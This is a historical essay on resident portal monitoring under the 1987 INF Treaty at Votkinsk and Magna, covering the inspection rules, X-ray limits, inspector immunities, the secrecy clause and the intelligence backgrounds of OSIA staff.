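# Intelligence officers and incidental collection in INF Treaty portal monitoring

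## The INF Treaty and the two monitored missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to build no more. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

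The SS-20 worried Western governments more than any other Soviet missile. It could carry three warheads about 5,000 kilometres from a mobile launcher, and the Soviet Union began deploying it in 1977. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe, including the Pershing II, and to seek negotiations at the same time. This chronology comes from a staff history of the talks by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Staples (1988) circulated that history within the government, in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*, before it went to the Senate.

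Before the INF Treaty, no US treaty had put American inspectors on Soviet soil or Soviet inspectors on American soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). The Defense Department set up the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) in January 1988 to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors. Its director, General Roland Lajoie, described five kinds of inspection in a talk during the treaty's first year (Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*). Visiting teams carried out four of these. They checked the declared stocks, watched the destruction of missiles, confirmed that emptied bases had closed, and could come back at short notice. The fifth was portal monitoring, in which each side could keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. These inspectors checked around the clock what left through the gate but had no right to enter the plant.

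### Why the Americans stayed at Votkinsk

The American post was at the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city of about 100,000 people in the Urals. According to the chapter on the two plants in OSIA's official history, Joseph Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), Votkinsk had assembled three of the banned missiles, including the SS-20, and was still assembling the SS-25. The treaty didn't cover the SS-25 because it has intercontinental range. The chapter is online as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

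The SS-20 and SS-25 were hard to tell apart from outside. Their first stages looked alike, and their sealed canisters and railcars were similar in size and weight. The useful differences were internal. The SS-20 had two stages and a second stage 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25 had three stages and a second stage 3.07 metres long. Lajoie told his audience that the second stages were within six inches of being identical. By Harahan's figures, the gap was 20 centimetres, or about eight inches, still a small difference to detect inside a sealed canister in a railcar.

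The treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987) provided a partial check on missiles already at their bases. Up to six times a year, for at most three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the SS-25 garages at a base and bring the missiles out on their launchers, so that American national technical means (a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites) could observe them. This did not help with missiles leaving the factory, which were already sealed in canisters that satellites could not see into.

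The United States had once proposed permanent monitoring at the gates of missile plants, but this no longer seemed essential after both sides agreed to give up the whole class of missiles and to stop all production and flight-testing. Then in October 1987 Soviet negotiators disclosed that the first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 looked so similar that an inspector could not easily tell them apart by eye. The Americans now needed a way to be sure that SS-25 first stages were not going into new SS-20s. According to the paper that Staples circulated, the Soviet side responded by reviving the American proposal and offering Votkinsk. Lajoie, however, remembered the American side as particularly insistent on resident inspectors. Both accounts may be right, because the Americans wanted that assurance and the Soviet Union wanted to go on building the SS-25.

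The final text let each side produce a permitted missile with one stage that resembled a stage of a banned missile, provided that no other stage did. Inspectors therefore had to check the second stage. They also had to consider that the plant might ship a complete SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) presents this as the main American concern. Lajoie took it seriously enough to want an X-ray machine at the gate, though he granted that the one place in the Soviet Union with 30 resident Americans was not the most likely place to cheat.

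Monitoring one gate could not detect missiles hidden elsewhere, and in early 1988 American agencies disagreed about how many SS-20s existed. A press clipping in a CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), reported that the Soviet Union had declared 650, while the CIA and the State Department estimated 700 and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. In a speech in the same file, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, argued that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without detection, so a secret stock would not amount to a militarily significant force. The portal's purpose was to watch the plant where new SS-20s "could most readily be assembled", and how much the inspectors needed to see should be judged by that modest purpose.

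### The matching right at Magna

The United States monitored Votkinsk because the plant made a permitted missile that looked like a banned one. The United States made no such missile, so the Soviet Union had no equivalent plant to monitor. In such cases, the treaty let the other side monitor an agreed plant that had formerly produced banned missiles. It named Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, 15 miles west of Salt Lake City, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II from 1982 until June 1987.

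Harahan attributes this to reciprocity, the practice of treating the other side's inspectors as one's own are treated. In the section of his history titled *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, on the Federation of American Scientists' site, he adds that nearly every right and duty was mutual, so a decision at one plant affected the other. The treaty also provided that if, after the second year, neither country assembled a missile with a lookalike stage for twelve consecutive months, both would lose the right to monitor a plant. Since only the Soviet Union made such a missile, the Soviet post in Utah depended on continued production of the SS-25 in the Urals.

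Soviet inspectors at Magna were there to verify that no more Pershing II stages came out. Hercules was still making other rocket motors inside the monitored area, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out every week, as Harahan reports in the chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States had therefore accepted foreign observers outside a working defence plant, largely in exchange for its own access to Votkinsk.

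Earlier in 1987, American negotiators had proposed inspections of any suspect site. That summer they weighed the value of such inspections against the prospect of Soviet inspectors entering sensitive American facilities and private property. Concern about what those inspectors might learn led them to accept more limited inspections.

Both resident teams arrived on 2 July 1988. Colonel Douglas Englund led the Americans to Votkinsk, where an advance party brought their number to 24, and they began work that day. Colonel Anatoly Samarin brought a team of 22 to Utah and waited until 5 July to begin, out of respect for the American holiday, according to Harahan's account in the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The right to monitor lasted 13 years, ending at both plants on 31 May 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring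 under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. American monitors remained at Votkinsk under START, a later treaty on long-range weapons.

### Three kinds of information

Inspectors who spend weeks at the gate of a missile plant will learn more than whether a banned missile has come out. Collateral collection means using access granted for inspection to learn things of intelligence value beyond what compliance checking needs. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, treats the problem as a trade-off between the beneficial and adverse aspects of information. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on earlier work by Vaynman and Andrew Coe to argue that the trade-off is hardest where a state cannot verify from a distance and where inspectors must enter places that house permitted activity alongside the prohibited kind. Votkinsk comes close to this description, except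 that the inspectors stayed outside the plant and saw only its output.

Complaints that inspectors are spies tend to run together three kinds of information, and the differences matter.

The treaty entitles inspectors to certain information. At Votkinsk this included the measurements of any railcar big enough to hold an SS-20 and, eight times a year, a look inside an opened canister. The host (the state that owns the site) has agreed to disclose these things, so recording them is part of an inspector's job, even if a missile analyst at home would also like to read the notes.

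Inspectors also learned things they could not avoid learning while doing their job. At Votkinsk, establishing that a missile was not an SS-20 meant looking at an SS-25. "We are thus poking around a Soviet ICBM", Lajoie said, to verify a treaty that did not cover ICBMs. An inspector recalled in The Moscow Times (2015) that during a dispute in March 1990 the Soviet staff took the top off a canister, the Americans shone flashlights along the missile, and its three stages indicated an SS-25. The treaty entitled the Americans to know the number of stages, but they also saw whatever else the flashlights showed. Checking every departing missile also gave the team a fair idea of how many SS-25s the plant shipped, whether or not anyone intended it.

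Inspectors can also deliberately use their access to seek information that the check does not require, for instance by steering a conversation with a plant engineer towards the next missile design, or by choosing a site for inspection because of what else is there. American officials foresaw this before the treaty existed. In March 1987, when the United States was still proposing inspections on demand, one official said that it would answer a "patently not serious" Soviet inspection with an intelligence-gathering mission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*.

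A host has to deal with each of these kinds of information differently. It negotiates what inspectors are entitled to learn. It can reduce what they unavoidably learn only by changing the procedure, for example by agreeing to a narrower measurement or covering part of the object. To counter attempts to gather information under cover, it needs escorts to accompany the inspectors and counterintelligence to detect and block spying. Lajoie told reporters in Utah that escorts would make sure the Soviet inspectors "do what they have to, but no more".

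Information that inspectors cannot avoid seeing is hard to distinguish in practice from information they seek, because the difference lies in their intent and an escort can see only their actions. Technical expertise makes this harder, since it helps inspectors both verify a missile and learn about it. Lajoie put technical specialists on his visiting teams so that "we know exactly what we are looking at". He had himself served as an Army attaché in Moscow. He remarked that four years earlier he would have been in serious difficulty within 100 miles of the Soviet test range at Kapustin Yar. In August 1988, inspectors under his command stepped into a missile canister there to get out of the rain.

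### The surviving evidence

The treaty text reliably shows what each side had a right to do, but it does not show what the inspectors did. Harahan's history is the main source on their conduct and gives detailed dates, names and procedures. However, it is an official account that covers only the years to 1991, and none of its nine chapter titles refers to intelligence or counterintelligence.

Memoirs cover some of what the official history omits, but they rely on one person's memory many years later. Press reports can be useful on matters that officials preferred not to publicize. In May 1988, for example, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* listed counterintelligence officers among the Americans who would receive Soviet inspectors. But journalists also get details wrong. Lifflander writes that thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988, while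 Harahan writes that 22 arrived on 2 July. The official history is the safer source for such details.

The CIA has released some files in part, and they vary in usefulness. The negotiating history that Staples circulated helps explain why the portals existed. The file on monitoring resources is mostly Nitze's speech and newspaper cuttings, although its title suggests it would cover what the agency expected from inspection. Notices in the released copy mark 178 pages withheld in one place and 24 in another. The CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988) begins with three withheld pages, followed by material for answering the treaty's critics. Nobody outside the government can say whether the missing pages discuss collection by inspectors, and the gaps are not evidence for or against it.

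## The treaty's rules on what resident inspectors could see, record and disclose

Most of the limits on the resident inspectors were in documents separate from the main text of the INF Treaty. The treaty came with a Protocol on Inspections in December 1987, along with an annex on the inspectors' legal immunities. The US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* includes both. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that the US and Soviet governments supplemented the protocol with a memorandum in December 1989. The Federation of American Scientists hosts it as the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. The memorandum is detailed enough to list the model numbers of tape measures.

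By then the inspectors had been at the gates for nearly 18 months. However, according to the US State Department, a joint US-Soviet commission had settled many of the procedures at its first session, and both sides followed them before signing the memorandum. The memorandum is therefore a fair guide to much of the earlier practice.

These documents limited collateral collection mainly by controlling what inspectors could observe. They put much less restriction on what a government could do with those observations.

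### Choosing and removing inspectors

Within a day of the treaty's entry into force, each side had to give the other side three lists of up to 200 names each, for aircrew, inspectors on short visits and inspectors at the portal. The host then had 20 days to review them. It could strike any proposed portal inspector it found "unacceptable" without giving a reason.

Visiting inspectors had more protection than resident ones. According to the clause-by-clause analysis that Reagan sent to the Senate with the treaty in January 1988 (White House, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*), the host had no initial right to refuse visiting inspectors or aircrew. It could exclude them only on stated grounds, such as a criminal offence on its territory or an earlier expulsion.

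The host could also cite those grounds, or any violation of the inspection rules, to have a portal inspector removed after accepting him. The host decided whether a violation had occurred. Once it notified the other government, that government had to delete the inspector's name and remove him from the country immediately. The protocol provided no appeal.

None of these provisions mentions intelligence officers. A host that suspected a proposed resident of being one could refuse him without giving proof or revealing the source of its suspicion. The inspecting party did not have to disclose anyone's previous career, so the protocol did not help a host identify officers it did not already suspect. The protocol also required at least two members of every team to speak the host's language, a skill that intelligence services look for.

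The size of the list also favoured the inspecting party, which could have 200 approved names for 30 places. Under the 1989 memorandum, it decided when to rotate people in and out. It had to give the host seven days' notice with the names, but the host had no new right to object to anyone it had already approved. A government could therefore send a specialist from the list when it expected something interesting to leave the plant.

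The later START treaty kept the distinction between visitors and residents. Its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, available on FAS's site, uses "inspectors" for the visitors and "monitors" for the residents who lived at the plant gate. A host could object to an inspector only if he was under indictment on its territory or if it had convicted or expelled him, but it could object to any monitor it "found unacceptable". START also required each list to give dates and places of birth, and passport numbers where available, which would have made it easier for a host to check the names against its own files.

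Neither treaty text explains why residents faced the stricter rule. A likely reason is that someone who stays for months has more time to observe and more chances to make contacts than someone who leaves after a day. Refusing a resident also disrupted monitoring less, because the portal team was already in place and could wait for a replacement. If the host could freely reject visiting inspectors, it might delay a short-notice inspection by rejecting most of the list.

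### Escorts, questions and leisure travel

From when inspectors landed until they left, the host could have them escorted wherever it thought necessary. Unless the protocol provided otherwise, the escorts decided where inspectors could go. Escorts at the site had to include plant representatives. These representatives knew what was sensitive and could help protect it, but their presence also gave inspectors regular contact with people who knew the plant well.

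Inspectors could ask about ambiguities that arose during an inspection, but only through the escorts. They also had to relay spoken instructions to drivers at the gate through an escort. Under the written rules, an inspector had little reason to talk to a plant worker directly.

With the escorts' permission, portal inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site "solely" for leisure, and the host could send an escort along. For the Soviet team at Magna, that range included Salt Lake City. Visiting teams had no equivalent right, presumably because they did not need days off during a 24-hour inspection.

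The 1989 memorandum tightened this control by requiring the host to pay for the inspectors' transport within the 50 kilometres and by counting the drivers as escorts. An inspector who went on an outing by car would therefore have an escort even if the driver was the only person from the host's side.

Inspectors could also walk or drive along the plant's outer boundary, but they had to announce each patrol and could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved objects across it. Their radios could work on only one agreed frequency. According to FAS's copy of the memorandum, the host could examine the radios at any time to confirm this. A radio with a wider frequency range might have picked up the plant's own communications, which would explain the rule.

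### Equipment and cameras

Inspectors could bring documents, measuring tapes, scales, cameras, radiation detectors and other agreed equipment. Each time equipment entered the country, the escorts examined it at the point of entry with the inspectors present. Both sides had to be satisfied that it "cannot perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty". This test was demanding because it depended on what a device could do, regardless of its owner's intentions.

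If a device failed the test, the host impounded it until the team left. Equipment that stayed at the point of entry went into tamper-proof containers in a "dual key" store, which neither side could open alone. This guarded against inspectors swapping approved equipment for something more capable, and against the host tampering with the inspectors' instruments.

The portals needed far more equipment than visiting teams could carry, including computers, video systems and eventually an X-ray machine, so the 1989 memorandum added a separate procedure for large cargoes. At least ten days before a delivery, the inspecting party had to send an inventory listing the contents of every container and the planned location of each major item. The host checked the cargo against an agreed equipment list, and both sides signed a joint inventory before installation began. The inspectors had to hand over installation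 drawings and operating manuals. The host could watch the equipment being tested and used, and could have it removed at any time if it could do anything unrelated to inspection.

The host largely prevailed in disagreements. A team leader could explain why an item was needed, but if the escorts remained unconvinced, it did not go to the site. Both sides then recorded their views for their governments to consider.

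Under the original protocol, only the host could operate the inspectors' cameras during short visits, and it did so at the inspectors' request. The sentence setting this limit listed the kinds of inspection it covered by their treaty paragraph numbers and left out portal monitoring. Read literally, the protocol allowed resident inspectors to take their own photographs.

The treaty analysis that the White House sent to the Senate stated that "for all inspections, cameras will be operated only by the Inspected Party". The 1989 memorandum then removed any doubt about the portals by applying the photography procedures there too. Under those procedures, an escort took two instant photographs of an object with a measuring rod beside it. Each side kept one, so the host had a copy of every photograph that the inspectors obtained this way.

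Inspectors ran the video equipment themselves. The protocol allowed the inspecting party to install "surveillance systems" at the exits, and the equipment list for Votkinsk included television cameras on towers 7.6 metres high, a time-lapse recorder and a video printer. The Soviet list for Magna also included cameras and a recorder. Inspectors could therefore keep a continuous visual record of traffic at the gate without asking an escort to take pictures. The host was protected because the cameras had a fixed field of view and it knew where they were.

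### One railcar at the Votkinsk gate

The rules' combined effect is clearest in the example of a single railcar carrying an SS-25 out of the Votkinsk plant under the procedures in the 1989 memorandum. The plant's only exits were one rail line and one road, side by side at the portal.

**Declaration.** At least 30 minutes before the railcar reached the portal, the Soviet side had to tell the inspectors when to expect it and whether it held a missile at least as large and as heavy as an SS-20. The Soviet side declared that this railcar did, so the inspectors learned that a large missile was leaving, and when. The declaration did not have to include the missile's serial number, its destination or the unit that would receive it.

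The railcar then passed between rows of infrared lights and sensors at no more than ten kilometres an hour. The sensors measured its dimensions and sent them to the inspectors' data centre. A railcar shorter than 14 metres could proceed without further inspection. This one was longer, so the inspectors could look inside.

The 14-metre limit came from the length of an SS-20 without its front section, which the two sides had fixed in an agreed minute in May 1988. The United States said then that it would not inspect anything smaller than a complete SS-20 canister. This would have exempted a bare SS-20 without its front section, and the Soviet side gave an assurance that nothing of that size would leave the plant. The later rule at least allowed inspectors to look into any railcar long enough to hold one. They still could not see what the plant sent out in shorter vehicles, such as small components.

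The protocol also gave inspectors the right to weigh vehicles, and they could inspect a vehicle further only if it was both large enough and heavy enough. The 1989 memorandum suspended weighing at Votkinsk. In return, inspectors could look inside every railcar of 14 metres or more, whatever its weight. Either side could restore weighing with six months' notice, if both had agreed on the scales. The Americans could now see into more railcars but could not weigh a loaded SS-25 canister car, and its weight would probably have interested a missile analyst. The text does not show whether this was a reason for the change.

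The inspectors could now enter or look into the railcar and measure the canister from the outside, while escorts watched and certified the measurements. The inspectors could not yet see the missile inside the canister.

If the Soviet side had declared that this railcar held no missile, the inspectors would still have looked inside. If they had seen no container or covered object large enough to hold an SS-20, the inspection would have ended. If they had seen one, the Soviet side would have had to prove that it was not an SS-20 and did not contain one. The protocol did not prescribe a method of proof at this point, so the Soviet side would have had some freedom to choose one that revealed as little as possible.

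The protocol gave the Americans the right to image the contents of any canister declared to contain a missile. The memorandum narrowed this to part of one stage. CargoScan, the American X-ray system, could image the full 307-centimetre cylindrical length of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at the end where the scan began and 7 centimetres at the other, for a total of 339 centimetres.

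Even within that length, the image could show only two strips, one at the top and one at the bottom, each beginning 69.5 centimetres from the missile's centre line. The band between them, 139 centimetres high, was off limits. The strips included the outer edges of the motor casing and the points where its ends began to curve, so inspectors could work out the stage's length and diameter. At the nominal resolution of 7.2 millimetres per pixel, the 20-centimetre difference between the second stages of the SS-20 and the SS-25 would span about 28 pixels. The inspectors could tell the missiles apart without seeing the inside of the motor, the other two stages or the front section.

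Soviet staff could check that the inspectors kept to these limits. They marked the permitted area on the outside of the railcar and placed radiation detectors inside and outside it. They could also shield the rest of the missile. If the detectors showed that the X-rays had gone beyond the permitted area, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviet side watched, then repeat the scan. The inspectors also had to notify the Soviet side before switching on the X-ray machine, even for a test. If the machine broke down and the inspectors could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could usually leave without a scan.

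These rules were in place by the end of 1989, but they did not prevent a serious quarrel over imaging a few months later.

Up to eight times a year, the Americans could ask the Soviets to open the front end of a canister. The missile stayed inside, and escorts were present throughout. Under the protocol, inspectors could measure the length and diameter of the missile's stages to confirm that the treaty permitted the missile, but the 1989 procedures mentioned measuring only the second stage.

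This was the most revealing step, because the inspectors looked at the missile itself. The limit of eight made it rare, but the inspectors chose when to use it, so the plant could not predict which canister would be opened. What they learned beyond the measurements depended on how much was visible from the open end. The rules allowed only an occasional look from one direction, but an expert could still remember what was there.

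Within three days of the end of each month, the team leader gave the escorts a factual report in English and Russian. It contained the number of vehicles declared to hold large missiles, the canister measurements and any stage measurements from the viewings. Both sides signed it and kept a copy. The Soviet government therefore knew what the Americans had officially recorded, including the monthly count from which the Americans could infer production. The Soviet government had no right to see the inspectors' own notes.

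### The lower threshold at Magna

The same method exposed a different range of objects to inspection in Utah because Soviet inspectors there were looking for a single Pershing II stage, which is much smaller than an SS-20 canister. The memorandum allowed them to look inside any vehicle that could carry cargo at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. A truck that would have left Votkinsk without further inspection could therefore be searched at Magna.

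The Soviet side also agreed not to install an X-ray machine for as long as both parties accepted this arrangement. In exchange, its inspectors could see and measure every missile stage above the size limit that left the American plant. The Americans at Votkinsk could look inside a canister only eight times a year. Both sides based the size limit on the banned missile, so that missile's size determined how much inspectors saw of permitted ones. Because the banned American missile was smaller, inspections revealed more at the American plant.

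### Immunity and private papers

Most of the rules described so far favoured the host, but the annex on immunities favoured the inspectors. It was based on the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, and the analysis sent to the Senate compared its purpose to that of diplomatic immunity, which allows diplomats to work without interference.

The host could not arrest or detain an inspector or search his papers or correspondence, and it could prosecute him only if his own government waived his immunity. Portal inspectors' living quarters and offices were inviolable, a protection that visiting inspectors did not need. An inspector kept his immunity for official acts after he went home.

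Inspectors still had to obey the host's laws and stay out of its internal affairs. If the host believed that an inspector had abused his immunity, the two governments had to consult, and the host could also have him removed. But it could not search his desk for notes kept for an intelligence agency, so it might have to act on suspicion or on what its escorts had seen.

This protection made written notes safer than conversation. Inspectors had a right to telephone their embassy, but over lines the host provided, which at Votkinsk included two direct lines to Moscow. They had to assume that the Soviet side could listen to their calls.

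The 1989 memorandum allowed the team leader or a deputy to visit the embassy up to once a week, accompanied by another team member. The inspectors' papers remained inviolable on these trips, but the host could inspect all their personal baggage. A leader could therefore carry a notebook from Votkinsk to the American embassy without Soviet officials reading it, but he would have had trouble hiding a device or a piece of hardware in a suitcase.

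START later reduced the protected space slightly. It still protected residents' living quarters and papers, but FAS's copy of the START protocol excludes offices in the operations center from the inviolable premises. The text contains no reason for the exception.

### The secrecy clause

The protocol also barred inspectors from disclosing information from inspections "except with the express permission of the inspecting Party", even after their assignment ended. The inspecting Party is the state that carries out the inspection, so an American at Votkinsk needed permission from the United States and a Soviet inspector at Magna needed it from the Soviet Union. This suggests that the rule was not a promise to keep the host's secrets from the other side's intelligence services.

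On its face, the clause prevented an inspector from talking to a journalist or publishing what he had seen without his government's approval. It did not prevent him from reporting to that government or limit which of its agencies could read the report. It also gave the host country no say in whether the inspector's government released the information more widely.

The official American explanation supports this reading. The clause-by-clause analysis in the White House's message restated the rule as a ban on disclosure "except as authorized by the Inspecting Party", and mentioned neither consent from the host nor any limit on sharing information within the inspecting government. The same message listed the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency among the bodies that had played important roles in developing the treaty. At least one of the two agencies very likely noticed that the clause let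 inspectors report to them with their government's permission.

Another inspection agreement, the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), published with British legislation, restricts only when information from inspections can be "publicly disclosed". The INF clause doesn't include the word "publicly", so read strictly, it would have required an inspector to have permission before telling anyone, even a colleague in another agency. This made little difference in practice, because the government that wanted the information was also the one that could give permission.

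Other provisions offer some support for a stricter reading. Inspections had to follow the treaty's objectives, equipment had to be incapable of unrelated tasks, and inspectors received immunities so that they could implement the treaty. A host could therefore argue that an inspector who set out to gather other intelligence was violating the conditions of inspection, and could have him removed. But that argument concerns the inspector's conduct at the site. An inspector who saw an SS-25 during an authorised viewing had done nothing wrong, and none of these provisions prevented his government's missile analysts from using what he reported.

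## The inspection agency's staff and the dispute over counterintelligence officers

Reagan ordered the Defense Department to set up OSIA on 15 January 1988, less than six months before inspections could begin. The United States had nobody trained for the work, but it had officers and enlisted linguists who spoke Russian and knew the Soviet armed forces. Many had gained that knowledge in intelligence work.

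### Where the inspectors came from

Scott Ritter, a Marine first lieutenant who joined OSIA in its first weeks, described these people in *Arms Control, With a Heart*, his 2017 Truthdig tribute to Colonel Englund. Some had held intelligence posts on submarines, ships and reconnaissance aircraft or at listening stations on land. Others had been military attachés, who work openly at an embassy and report on the host country's armed forces. Still others came from the Military Liaison Mission, a small American unit accredited to the Soviet forces in East Germany. Ritter wrote that the unit's real, unstated job was to spy on those forces. In 1985 a Soviet sentry shot and killed one of its officers, Major Arthur Nicholson, as he tried to photograph a military facility.

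Willford (1997), in *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*, confirms the outline. According to this official account, the first Army officers had been attachés in the Soviet Union, members of the liaison mission, or soldiers in Pershing II battalions. The first Air Force officers had been attachés or had served in cruise missile wings. The missile veterans had no obvious connection with intelligence, but they were useful because they knew the American weapons that Soviet inspectors would come to see.

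General Lajoie had several of these backgrounds. He had commanded a battalion at Fort Bragg, served as an attaché in Moscow and Paris, and headed the liaison mission at the time of Nicholson's death. He personally chose the first 20 leaders of the visiting teams because he expected to have no time for thorough training or detailed guidance. He told Harahan that he looked for familiarity with the Soviet environment, but "mostly, I wanted somebody whose judgment I could trust". Most of the 20 had at least 15 years' service, an advanced degree and good Russian.

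Englund and Colonel George Connell, a Marine, ran the portal monitoring directorate. Both had been defence attachés in Moscow. According to Ritter's *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right* (2022), they had also trained as foreign area officers, whom the services prepare to work on one region through language study, a graduate degree and time abroad. For the first 16 months they took turns commanding the Votkinsk site, three or four weeks at a time.

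There were not enough such people. By Ritter's account, the Defense Department asked the Marine Corps for a major who spoke fluent Russian. The Corps could find no major or captain who did, so it sent Ritter, an artillery unit's intelligence officer with two years of college Russian. Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, who had served in the liaison mission with Lajoie, was organising the visiting teams. He stopped Ritter in a hallway and questioned him in Russian about the treaty. Ritter did badly, and Kelley refused to let him join a team.

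It is impossible to say what share of the staff came from intelligence. Harahan's appendices give OSIA's staff as 241 in 1990 and 517 in 1991, up from the 40 who reported for work on 8 February 1988. But they group staff by branch of service, with civilians listed separately, and do not give earlier careers. Willford explains that much of the growth in 1991 came from preparations for a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, so that year's figure is also a poor guide to the INF inspectors.

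### Deputies from other agencies

In December 1987 a ten-person task force under Brigadier General Eugene Daniel considered where in the government to put the inspectors. The main alternative to the Defense Department was the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had 188 employees and a budget of $29 million. The Defense Department had 3.3 million people and $293 billion. The task force doubted that the smaller agency could be ready in time. It also considered the service chiefs' concern about Soviet inspectors on American bases. In the OSIA provision of the *National Defense Authorization Act*, the U.S. Congress later endorsed the choice of the Defense Department, partly because that choice had protected "sensitive national security assets".

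The State Department and the arms control agency had wanted a larger role in OSIA. Neither got control of it, but each supplied one of Lajoie's three deputies. George Rueckert, who had helped negotiate the treaty, came from the arms control agency as principal deputy. Raymond Smith, a diplomat with experience in Moscow, handled international negotiations. The director of the FBI chose the third, Edward Curran, who was deputy director for counterintelligence from March 1988 to October 1990.

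Someone from the FBI was a natural choice because the Bureau was responsible for counterintelligence against Soviet inspectors in the United States. The post also gave OSIA a senior official responsible for guarding against spying, in an agency that otherwise had strong reasons to make inspections run smoothly.

OSIA's inspectors recorded what they saw, and other government agencies had "the mission of providing and analyzing information" on compliance, according to Harahan's second chapter, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. OSIA itself did not judge whether the Soviet Union was complying. A formerly secret directive at the Reagan Library left compliance analysis with the existing Arms Control Verification Committee structure, though it gave OSIA's director a seat on the INF steering group. OSIA therefore had to pass its inspection findings to other agencies for the treaty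 to work. An intelligence analyst could receive information from Votkinsk this way without giving an inspector any special instructions.

### Past careers and present orders

People who call an inspector an intelligence officer may mean different things. An inspector with an intelligence background has previously collected or analysed information about a foreign state. One with an intelligence assignment has orders to collect such information during the inspection. One with a counterintelligence assignment has the job of protecting colleagues and secrets from the other side's spies.

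Lajoie, Englund and Connell had intelligence backgrounds, if attaché work counts. So did John Sartorius, a junior officer at Votkinsk who had monitored Soviet forces' communications as an enlisted linguist. His Russian also helped him settle the 1990 dispute with Soviet officials over X-rays. Ritter remembers him as the team's expert on the treaty text and gives him much of the credit for the compromise that ended the dispute.

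The Soviet government must have known something about these careers, since attachés serve with the host country's knowledge. It could have refused Englund and Connell, but both served. Soviet officials evidently did not consider earlier service in Moscow disqualifying, and they may have preferred men whose habits they already knew.

An officer's orders were much harder for a host to discover. Officers assigned to intelligence and counterintelligence might come from the same service and have similar training, and both would take an interest in who approached the Americans and why. The Soviets could easily mistake an officer sent to protect his colleagues for a spy.

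### Contractors in most of the places

Most of the Americans at Votkinsk were contractors rather than serving officers. Daniel had instructions to keep the new agency small, and he recommended that contractors run the monitoring equipment. In June 1988 Hughes Technical Services, a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft, won a $1.8 million contract for the work. The company could fill up to 23 of the 30 places, according to the chapter of Harahan's history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The site commander, his deputy and a few treaty specialists, some of them OSIA civilians, filled the rest.

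OSIA's own teams did the work for the first six or seven weeks while Hughes hired and trained its staff. The contractors arrived in mid-August and served as both inspectors and technicians. Phyllis Sanders, a Hughes nurse who had worked in a trauma centre in Oakland, arrived in 1991. She wrote in a letter that everyone on the team took 12-hour shifts watching traffic from the plant. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the letter from the history. Thom Moore, another team member, was a musician and songwriter.

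When the contractors were at full strength, officers and OSIA civilians together held about a quarter of the places, but they filled the senior positions and decided what to measure and what to protest. The available accounts do not include the number of Hughes linguists and technicians who had once worked in military intelligence, so the number of residents with an intelligence background cannot be inferred from the contractor majority.

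### The Soviet staff

Much less is known about the Soviet inspectors and the officials who dealt with the Americans. Lajoie's counterpart in the talks to prepare for the inspections was General Major Vladimir Medvedev, who directed the Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The American centre of the same name was part of the State Department and passed official treaty messages to Moscow. Medvedev's role in the talks suggests that the Soviet centre had wider responsibilities.

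At the Votkinsk plant, Department 162 carried out the treaty. Anatoly Tomilov directed it, and his deputy, Vyacheslav Lopatin, dealt with technical security, according to Ritter. Harahan's history describes Tomilov as an official of the Ministry of Defense Industries. The Americans thus dealt every day with people whose ministry built the missiles, and who had their own reasons to keep the plant's secrets and ship its products on time.

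In his memoir *How Not to Become a Spy*, Lifflander writes that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had told the young women who escorted the Americans to watch for signs of espionage. The book is partly a comedy and a love story, but it is a first-hand account by an American inspector who had no part in the argument at OSIA.

The official history lists the leaders of the Soviet team in Utah but includes little else about the team. Nine men led it between July 1988 and May 1991, usually for about two months at a time. Samarin, the first, returned for three more tours. The list doesn't include ranks or earlier careers, so it can't be used to compare the Soviet team's intelligence experience with the Americans'.

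### The plan for polygraphs at Votkinsk

In the spring of 1988 Curran needed help setting up a counterintelligence programme. Ritter, who needed a job, volunteered, although he wrote in the Truthdig tribute that he knew "practically next to nothing about counterintelligence". His immediate superior, an Air Force colonel, was away for several months, which left Ritter, a lieutenant, in charge.

Ritter first learned that he was not responsible for the visiting teams. Officials saw little chance of the KGB recruiting or compromising a team member, because the teams would stay close together and spend little time in the Soviet Union. The residents at Votkinsk, however, would live among Soviet citizens for weeks or months. With Curran's approval, Ritter took the problem to the Pentagon office responsible for counterintelligence and had a plan within weeks.

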